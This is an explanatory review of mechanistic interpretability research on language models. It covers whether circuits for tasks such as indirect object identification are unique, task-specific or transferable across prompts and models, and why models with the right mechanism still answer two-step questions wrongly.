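Chen and colleagues take their results as evidence that good circuits for a task don't all share an essential core. They ran the IOI search 20 times, penalising overlap between circuits. The 20 circuits used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. But something in the model makes those 11 unusually useful. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and with those 11 connections alone, the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one on over 90% of prompts.

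From these 11, they extracted a chain of just three connections, which is right on 86.7% of prompts:

input text → first MLP block → head 7 in layer 10 → output

The circuit's layout suggests how only three connections can perform so well. The head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. In the intact model, the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and so lowers the score of the right answer. If this reading is correct, the three-connection circuit comes close to solving the task by counting names, using a head that normally hinders the model.

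The full model does not depend on the chain in any simple way. Cutting any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or above, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. Since one cut is enough to break the chain, the second must do its damage through other routes. 31% is also well below what guessing would give, so the damaged model tends to give the wrong name rather than simply lacking the information.

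When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using any of the three connections, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% for the full set of IOI prompts. It did find good circuits without them when prompts that begin "Mary and John" and prompts that begin "John and Mary" were treated as separate tasks. So whether the chain counts as indispensable depends on whether IOI is treated as one task or two.

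### Different circuits, same computation

Two different lists of connections can describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads a series of random words, sees the first few again, and has to give the word that followed them the first time. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using words of different frequencies and three random samples for each frequency.

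In the largest model, circuits found using words of the same frequency had an average overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits found using words of different frequencies. But the circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections found only for words of one frequency improved performance on words of other frequencies almost as much as on words of that frequency. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

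Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. They found that the circuits for the two rules differed in what they could do as well as in their connections. They conclude that a search on the copying task finds one of a class of equivalent circuits.

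Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, possibly because they judged circuits by a different standard. Makou and colleagues' procedure keeps a connection if removing it noticeably changes the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and it replaces removed connections with their values on an altered prompt. Chen and colleagues' main search scores a circuit only on whether it makes the right choice, and it sets removed connections to zero. When Chen and colleagues tried both standards with another search method on IOI, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.34 for matching all the probabilities and 0.064 for choosing the right name. They suspect that the stricter standard mainly preserves connections with no special role in the task. It may also exclude shortcuts like the three-connection chain, which makes the right choice without reproducing much else.

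A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that looks sufficient may therefore get much of its accuracy from connections outside it.

### Is a task's circuit specific to that task?

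One task can have many circuits, but one circuit might also serve many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours given in the prompt, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate how much patching each part of the model would change the answer without patching the parts one by one. The procedure was:

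1. For each of 1,000 prompts, keep the 10% of parts with the highest scores.
2. Define the task's circuit as the parts that made this selection for at least half of the prompts.
3. Measure how much of each prompt's selection the task's circuit covers. This is its consistency.
4. Set the circuit to zero, and compare the damage to its own task with the average damage to that task from removing the other five tasks' circuits. The difference is the specificity gap.

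If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by an average of 55, the gap is 5 points. Li and Subramani did all of this twice, first with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and then with single neurons in the MLP blocks.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
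| Consistency, RelP (median) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks varied little from prompt to prompt, and they usually passed a necessity test because removing them hurt performance more than removing random components of the same kinds. But removing a task's own circuit did hardly more harm than removing another task's circuit. A researcher who had studied only addition might well have concluded that the circuit was specific to addition.

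Circuits of neurons had the opposite problem. They covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt, although removing a task's circuit harmed that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. A few neurons matter for the task in general, but most of the neurons the method selects change with the prompt. Sparse-autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

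The choice of method also made a large difference to a circuit's contents, and seemed to matter more than the choice of task. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

Much of this overlap comes from the MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits EAP-IG found. Each model has 234 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), so a circuit with 10% of them has about 23. Circuits of that size made almost entirely of MLP blocks are almost certain to overlap, because each model has only 26 such blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two picked out relevant words regardless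 of the task.

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block in different ways. The low specificity of the larger circuits therefore shows that removing whole blocks is too crude a way to separate addition from science questions, not that the two involve the same computation.

Neuron circuits were not always specific to their tasks, since removing the one for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. At a coarser level, addition seems to have some components of its own. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in the addition circuit and not in the other task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. For the other five tasks, removing the components exclusive to a task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

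### Do language and arithmetic have separate circuits?

Individual tasks might be too narrow a unit of analysis. Perhaps a model has separate mechanisms for broader abilities, as the human brain appears to have for language and mathematics.

Hanna and colleagues extracted circuits for ten tasks from five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and five used language for something else, such as recalling capitals or tracking objects. The circuits for tasks about form hardly overlapped with each other (median 0.15), and the overlap between the two groups was only slightly lower (median 0.11). If grammar had its own region, the circuits for grammatical tasks would overlap with each other and not with the rest.

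Running each circuit on the other tasks, however, gave median faithfulness scores of 0.11 and 0.14 within the two groups, and only 0.01 and 0.05 across them. Circuits therefore transfer slightly better to tasks of the same kind, but even there they recover little of the model's performance.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, made a more controlled comparison. Their ten tasks kept some things fixed while changing others:

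- Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and calculating "two times one plus three" use different words for the same sum.
- Writing "2 * 1 + 3" out in words uses the same input as the first task but needs no calculation.
- Saying which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first requires the structure of the expression but not its value.
- Finding the head word of the lowest phrase in "many students study" is a similar question about a sentence.

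In the two models that Kisako and colleagues report in most detail, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for the two kinds of calculation resembled each other, but those for calculating and transcribing the same expression did not. So the circuits depend on more than the symbols in the prompt. Arithmetic and linguistic circuits mostly failed on each other's tasks, even for the two questions about structure, where one might most expect shared machinery. The circuits for choosing what to calculate first and for calculation also did not transfer fully in either direction. The researchers suggest that the models may not do sums step by step as people do.

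Circuits can look separate in Kisako and colleagues' experiments and unspecific in Li and Subramani's because removing a circuit and running it alone are different tests. Suppose addition needs parts S and A, and agreement needs S and G. Removing the agreement circuit takes away S, so addition fails. Running only the agreement circuit leaves out A, so addition fails again. The circuits look shared in the first test and separate in the second, and both results are correct because the circuits have S in common but differ in A and G. Kisako and colleagues also worked with connections, which are finer than whole components.

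The separation they found depends partly on how many connections a circuit includes. Llama's circuit for writing out expressions could also do some arithmetic when it included the top 2.5% of connections. In Qwen3-8B, this kind of transfer fell when they kept only as many connections as each task needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. The study also relies on EAP-IG alone, which is a real weakness given how much the two attribution methods disagreed. Failure to transfer also does not mean that two abilities are independent, since damage to S in the example above would destroy both.

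### What "the circuit for IOI" refers to

Chen and colleagues maintain that the circuits researchers find are still meaningful and causally relevant, and that each is one of many ways the model can carry out the task. Li and Subramani add that shared components may be a sign of useful general machinery, such as a way to retrieve information from the prompt, and might help a model handle new tasks.

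If a circuit passes a sufficiency test, the model's weights contain connections that can produce the right answers on the tested prompts under the chosen ablation. If removing the circuit hurts performance more than removing a random set of connections of the same size, those connections also matter to the intact model. Neither result requires the circuit to be unique. For some purposes, such as finding a place to intervene on the output, it may not matter which of several circuits a researcher has found.

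The defence does not support claims that depend on the model having only one circuit for the task. A sufficient circuit may use different steps from those the model normally takes. Damaging one circuit can leave the ability intact, and may remove several other abilities. Not finding a particular circuit is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, and a monitor that checks only one circuit may miss the ability when the model produces the answer another way.

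For IOI alone, "the circuit" could mean Wang and colleagues' 26 heads with the MLP blocks left running, either of the two circuits with over 1,100 connections, or a chain of three. Some of these describe GPT-2 better than others. Runs of the intact model support Wang and colleagues' account, because the name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its score. The chain's presumed method fails the same check, because its head does not normally spread its attention evenly or favour "Mary". Evidence from intact runs can therefore rule out a sufficient circuit as the model's usual method, but it can't single out one of two procedures when both run on every input. This is the case in the exclusive-or network, where the accurate answer is that the model uses both.

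A single task name can also cover cases that the model handles differently. IOI, for example, has different sufficient circuits for its two name orders. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found that each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. "The circuit for ability X" can therefore be ambiguous because X has several circuits, because the circuit also serves Y, or because X is a collection of tasks that the model handles differently.

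## Does a circuit found on one kind of prompt or model carry over to others?

Researchers usually find a circuit in one model, on prompts built from a few templates. A claim about a capability covers many more inputs, and people often extend it to other models. When a model succeeds on a new kind of prompt, it may use the same components in the same way, use them differently, or use other components.

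### Prompts that repeat both names

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested how far the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small extends. They compared ordinary IOI prompts with two variants that repeat the right name as well as the wrong one:

- Base IOI: "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to"
- DoubleIO: "When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to"
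- TripleIO: "When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench. John gave a drink to"

The right answer is always "Mary". But the procedure Wang and colleagues attributed to the circuit discards every repeated name, which leaves no name to output for the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. If the circuit instead suppressed only the most frequent name, it would output "John" on the TripleIO prompt, where "Mary" occurs three times.

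Nainani and colleagues ran the full model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

GPT-2 small does worse on the variants, but a logit difference of 2.118 still makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". The model must therefore do more than discard repeated names.

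The circuit beats the full model on both variants, and it does slightly better on TripleIO prompts than on the original prompts. But a faithfulness of 2.59 means that the circuit no longer describes what the model does. A researcher who checked only the circuit's accuracy, which was nearly perfect, would wrongly conclude that the mechanism carries over very well.

### S2 hacking

The circuit owes its success to the way researchers test circuits:

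1. On a base prompt, the second "John" is the only repeated name. Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore includes the paths that run from that word through the duplicate-token and induction heads. It leaves out the matching paths from other words, which had little effect on base prompts.
2. To run the circuit alone, the experimenter mean-ablates every path outside it.
3. On a DoubleIO prompt, the second "Mary" is a repetition too. In the intact model, the heads detect it and pass the signal on. In the test, the ablation has cut those paths, so the only repetition signal that gets through is the one for "John".
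4. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

The ablation already determines which name to suppress, which is the hard part of the new task. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the subject's second occurrence. Nobody could have noticed it on base prompts, because they contain no competing repetition for the ablation to remove.

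They confirmed the explanation by measuring where the heads attend. For each head, they divided attention to the position that favours the right answer by attention to the matching position that favours the wrong one, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. The model and the circuit first diverge at a duplicate-token head in layer 3, whose ratio is close to 1 in the model and much higher in the circuit. Two induction heads in layer 5 show the same pattern. One S-inhibition head in layer 8 has a ratio of about 1 in the model and more than 2 in the circuit.

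Two S-inhibition heads in layer 7 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the intact model. They may be why GPT-2 small usually gets DoubleIO prompts right.

Like Makelov and colleagues' patches, the intervention leaves out something that would have counteracted the effect, so it produces a result the undisturbed model would not.

### The same heads with extra connections

To find out how the model handles the variants, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the paths that the test had cut. They also repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching on the new prompts.

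| | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections in the circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of connections already in the base circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Logit difference, circuit | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Faithfulness | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

All ten connections added for DoubleIO start at the second "Mary". They let the repetition of "Mary" count against the right answer, which makes the circuit worse at the task but a better description of the model.

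The complete overlap in heads is weak evidence of reuse, because a search that starts from the base circuit and adds to it can't lose any of the original heads. Path patching across the whole model gives better evidence. The heads with the largest effects were again the known name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no new name mover was strong enough to include. GPT-2 small therefore seems to reuse these heads, though this doesn't rule out other sufficient circuits that have little in common with this one.

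The two circuits overlap by 92% but behave differently. Ten connections out of 120 account for the gap between a logit difference of 2.722 and one of 1.621.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalises better than researchers had thought. This is fair for the heads, but the original connections and the three-step procedure don't carry over as accounts of the model. The procedure also leaves out the order of the names, yet on DoubleIO prompts both the model and the new circuit do better when "Mary" comes before "John". Nainani and colleagues suspect that this is due to a previous-token head in layer 2, which attends much more to whichever name came first, but they leave the details open.

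Even a head that keeps its role may not work the same way on every prompt. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues, who traced the IOI computation separately for each prompt. The circuits they found fell into families that depended on the prompt template, and the same name mover head could carry quite different internal signals in different templates.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

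Running a circuit alone simplifies the model, and researchers had already found similar trouble with other simplifications. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on strings of matched brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The models had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

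The models had perfect accuracy on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, and nearly perfect accuracy on strings with new patterns. Their accuracy was about 75% on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention head, which finds the most recent unmatched bracket. A head determines where to attend by comparing a list of numbers computed at the current position with a list computed at each earlier one. They reduced these lists to the few directions along which they varied most in training. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns its predictions often differed, although the original still handled them almost perfectly, so anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated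 the original.

Another simplification, which put all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position, had the opposite effect. It matched the original on familiar and new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on very deep nesting. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention and still failed, because it also attended to other brackets. The simplification removed this extra attention, much as the IOI test removes the signal from the second "Mary".

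The four-direction version probably failed because it kept only coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That may be enough for simple strings but not for harder ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows how easily finer information can be lost. The researchers trained networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd.

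The networks learned both properties perfectly, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters defined entirely by the easy property. A simplification that kept only these directions would discard information that half of the networks' answers depend on.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying a single head changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had never seen, than in Java. The gap was largest for words that had already occurred in the code. With one head simplified, the model's predictions for such words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in an unseen language. That head behaved like an induction head, which copies what followed an earlier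 occurrence of the same text. But they found no clear gap for Java code nested more deeply than the training code, so an unfamiliar input doesn't always expose a bad simplification.

### Rare and common words

In Makou and colleagues' copying task, by contrast, using rarer or more common words changed the circuit that the search found but apparently didn't change the model's computation.

In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model tested, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. This gap could mean that the models handle rare and common words differently, but the circuits from rarer words were also larger, which could explain why they transferred better.

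Some connections were found only for words of one frequency, but they help almost as much on other words, which is also evidence against a special mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these connections to the ones common to all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words of that frequency and by 73 points on the others.

Makou and colleagues also copied the internal state at the final position from a run on words of one frequency into a run on words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the words in the two runs were equally common. But the test worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so it shows that the models represent their answers in a common form across word frequencies, not that they reach them in the same way.

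A smaller experiment on choosing "is" or "are" gave similar results. Connections found for nouns of one frequency kept 94% to 99% of their benefit on nouns of other frequencies. However, the earlier advantage of circuits from rarer words reversed in four of the five models, which supports the view that the advantage came from circuit size.

The models' predictions formed earlier for common words (61% to 72% of the way through the layers) than for rare words (78% to 90%).

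The copying mechanism works for words of any frequency, but it failed on a slightly different rule. When the missing word came before the repeated sequence instead of after it, accuracy was 0%, although this looks to a person like the same task in reverse.

Makou and colleagues' method would also have missed the change that Nainani and colleagues found, because it makes one decision about each connection for all positions in the prompt. The connections added for DoubleIO run to heads that already receive the same kind of input from the second "John", and they differ from the existing ones only in the word they start from. If the circuits didn't distinguish positions, they would look identical for base IOI and DoubleIO.

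### Addition outside explicit sums

Some mechanisms work on inputs that look nothing like those researchers found them on. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the model in which features with recognisable meanings replace the MLP neurons. They used the copy to trace how features influence one another on a given prompt, then tested the result by altering features in the real model.

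To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer and separately works out its last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads the model to expect an answer ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues looked for other texts in which this feature was active, and found several where nobody had written a sum:

- In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45.
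- In a table of business costs, the figures rose by a roughly constant amount from row to row.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next item was the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

In the citation example, researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to calculate the last digit.

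The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it is given (4 + 5) * 3, features for "4 + 5" push towards the answer 9, but signs that a multiplication remains also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27.

These examples show that the feature does the same job in very different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues chose them by looking for places where the feature was active, so the examples don't show how often the model adds correctly in tables or citations. The researchers describe their case studies as existence proofs and say the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

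In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not find the answer by moving around a circle, although it represents the months as points on one.

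The researchers used distributed alignment search on each task separately to find the directions that carry its result. Then they copied the activity along those directions from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the number they had predicted, or that number plus 100. Copying from two questions that both had the answer "March" could make the model give 3 in one case and 15 in the other, depending on the sum behind each question. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February".

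Training a patch can create a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but this is less of a worry here because the training never rewarded turning months into numbers. Feucht and colleagues also trained probes only on sums and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to amplify the signal tenfold. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that contribute to the sum in every task. These results are much stronger evidence of reuse than an overlap between two circuits, because they identify the intermediate result the tasks share.

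Llama-3.1-8B wasn't equally good at every task that used the shared mechanism. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 97% of the questions about hours, 92% of those about weekdays and 82% of those about months. When it got a month wrong, it had often computed the right sum but converted it to the wrong month. The model also failed at explicit modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when 14 is divided by 12, even though the questions about months require much the same calculation.

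A representation of numbers may be useful even more widely. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix, a kind of spiral. Their interventions showed that this representation is very important for addition and subtraction and also contributes to multiplication, division and modular arithmetic.

### When do two models have the same circuit?

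To say that a circuit carries over to another model, we need a way to tell whether two circuits are the same. We can't simply compare the heads' numbers, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five respects in which mechanisms may correspond:

- Functional: the components do the same job in both models, wherever they are.
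- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or a similar fraction of the way through the model.
- Relational: they interact with other components in a similar way, as when an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they occupy similar regions in the space of the model's weights or activity.

Two circuits can match in only some of these respects, so anyone who claims that a circuit generalises should specify which ones they mean. Induction heads match well in the first four. Models of many sizes develop them at similar points in training, at similar relative depths and in combination with previous-token heads.

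Trott tested two of these respects on previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in their random seed. Trott measured the average share of attention that a head gives to the immediately preceding token in a set of English stories. Strong previous-token attention appeared very consistently across runs after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, though the location of the heads varied more. Larger models developed this attention earlier and more strongly.

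This is an easy test because the models share an architecture and training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and a head can attend to the previous token without helping with a particular task.

### The same behaviour with different heads

Xu (2026) tried a harder comparison in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each model uses about a billion parameters per token. Unlike the other two, OLMoE sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLP blocks. All three are good at IOI, scoring the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts.

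Xu looked in each model for heads with the attention patterns known from GPT-2 small, then mean-ablated one type of head at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. An answer counts as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
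|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

The type of head that matters most is different in each model. Removing OLMo's previous-token heads slightly improves its accuracy, whereas someone who had studied only Pythia would expect OLMo to fail without them. The effects in the table mostly don't come from general damage to the models. In OLMoE, for example, removing random heads from the same layers as the name movers lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. The evidence for OLMo's name movers is weaker, since removing random heads there lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

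Xu interprets these results as three implementations of the same task. The models do depend on different heads, but the differences may be smaller than they appear in the table. When only one type of head is removed, other heads can take over its role and hide its contribution. Pythia did slightly better without its name movers, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads changed its logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, which means it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

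The choice of measure also matters. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly affected its accuracy but lowered its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads clearly contribute to the choice between the two names. Accuracy is a poor guide to that choice because on about 41% of prompts OLMoE gives the highest score to a word that isn't a name. An ablation that made such words less likely would raise accuracy without making the model better at telling the names apart.

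Another task shows a similar contrast. Given a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. All three models did so on 99.6% of prompts. In each model, Xu removed the five heads that attended most strongly to the last two digits of the starting year. Accuracy fell by 69 points in Pythia, 5 points in OLMoE and less than 1 point in OLMo. Removing the heads weakened OLMo's preference for later years, but not enough to change many answers.

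Mechanisms may carry over better within a family of models. Makou and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed the IOI mechanism through training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The overall algorithm stayed the same even when the heads that carried it out changed. Pythia differs from the two OLMo models in architecture and training data, so Xu's comparison can't show which matters more. Xu also tested only one training run of each model, and some of the differences might appear between two runs of the same model.

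## Why can a model contain the right mechanism and still get the answer wrong?

A model can contain a mechanism that could produce the right answer and still get the answer wrong. The context may not activate the mechanism, its result may reach the next step too late or too weakly, or another mechanism may override it.

### Heads that are active on only some kinds of text

An attention head's weights have to add up to 1, so it can't ignore every token. Many heads instead put most of their weight on the first token of the text, from which they copy almost nothing. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to a first token whose contribution has size 0.01, and 0.05 to other tokens whose contributions have size 1. The size of its output is at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.06, so the head is practically off.

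*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head active at a token if it adds a significant amount to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters that followed two rules. After "t", "e" or a space, the next character was a copy of the one before the "t", "e" or space, so "at" was followed by "a". After any other character, the next one was drawn from a fixed table of probabilities. The trained model used its MLP block for the table and its only attention head for the copying. The head attended to the previous character at "t", "e" and spaces, and was dormant everywhere else. This model would presumably fail on a new string that required copying after "n", even though it contains a head that copies well.

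Guo and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama 2 7B, where head 25 in layer 16 was active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. Testing the head only on Wikipedia would therefore have missed its role in predicting code.

This doesn't yet show a wrong answer, because ordinary prose may not require whatever the head does for code. The head's inactivity would cause an error only if a text required that function but lacked the cues that activate it.

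Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, asked how many heads are inactive at once. They compared six signs of inactivity:

- The head gives the first token a large share of its attention.
- It concentrates its attention on very few tokens.
- The information it would copy from the first token (the token's value vector) is small.
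- Its value vectors are small on average.
- Its output is small at the last position.
- Its output is small on average across all positions.

The researchers got six more definitions by measuring each of these relative to the other heads in the same layer. They then tested 14 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. For every question, they set all heads that met a definition to zero.

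Using the best new definition of a dormant head for each model, the researchers could zero 12.2% of heads on average and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. This average slightly overstates the result because the best definition was picked separately for each model. The usual sign of a dormant head, heavy attention to the first token, identified only 4.6%. The difference was largest in the OLMo-2 models, where the researchers could zero at most 2.1% of heads using that sign, but 8% to 21% by choosing heads with small outputs. Attention patterns are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a head is contributing.

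The result also doesn't mean that 12% of heads are useless, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to zero separately for each input. A head they zeroed on one question may have been essential for another. Some of the zeroed heads may also have contributed something that self-repair made up for.

### How a model answers a two-step question

Most of the evidence on results that a model computes too late comes from questions that combine two facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave six open models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one, a model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out the intermediate step.

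The researchers excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. If a model completed "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model.

They read the models' internal states with a method called Patchscopes. It copies a state into the run on a different prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x". The copied state replaces the placeholder's. If the model then continues with "John Lennon", the state counts as encoding him. On questions that the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues found three stages:

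1. In the early layers, the state at the word "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon, the intermediate entity. Patchscopes detected the intermediate entity there in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.
2. In the middle layers, information moves from "Imagine" to the last word of the prompt. At least one of three methods detected this in 78% to 97% of cases. One of these methods blocked attention between the two positions and checked whether the answer changed.
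3. In the later layers, the state at the last word comes to encode Yoko Ono. Patchscopes detected the answer there in 71% to 86% of cases.

A model sometimes got a question wrong even though it answered both halves correctly when asked separately. The intermediate entity was still readable at the first position in 41% to 78% of these cases, but the final answer was readable at the last position in only 33% to 65%. Most of these errors therefore seem to arise after the first step.

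Biran and colleagues attribute the error to the model running out of layers. A transformer's computation passes through each layer once, and different layers store different facts. If the fact about Lennon's spouse is stored in layer 10, but the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12, the computation has already passed the layer where it could have looked up the answer.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate entity first became readable around layer 9 when the model succeeded and around layer 12 when it failed. The gap was smaller in the other five models, and in two of them the entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

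### Feeding a late result back into earlier layers

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation more directly with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and record its state at one position in a later layer.
2. Run it on the same question again, and insert that state at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the run continue from there and see what the model answers.

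If the later state contains "John Lennon", the layers that store facts about him can now use it. Unlike a patch from another prompt, this patch can't bring in the answer from outside, because the state comes from the model's own run on the same question.

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position. However, an error counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some corrections could be luck. Nobody knows in advance which pair to use, either. To interpret the figures, we would need to know how often the same number of random changes would produce the right answer.

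Luck probably doesn't explain all the successes, because they follow a pattern. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last word worked best when it moved the state from the upper layers to the lower ones. We would expect this if the lower layers contain facts that the upper layers lack.

### Why later layers may lack the fact

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model learned every fact individually. It also saw two-step questions during training, but only ones built from a certain subset of the facts. The researchers then gave it new two-step questions:

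| Was the first fact in that subset? | Was the second fact in that subset? | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The model could use almost any fact for the first step, but for the second step it needed a fact it had already seen combined with other facts.

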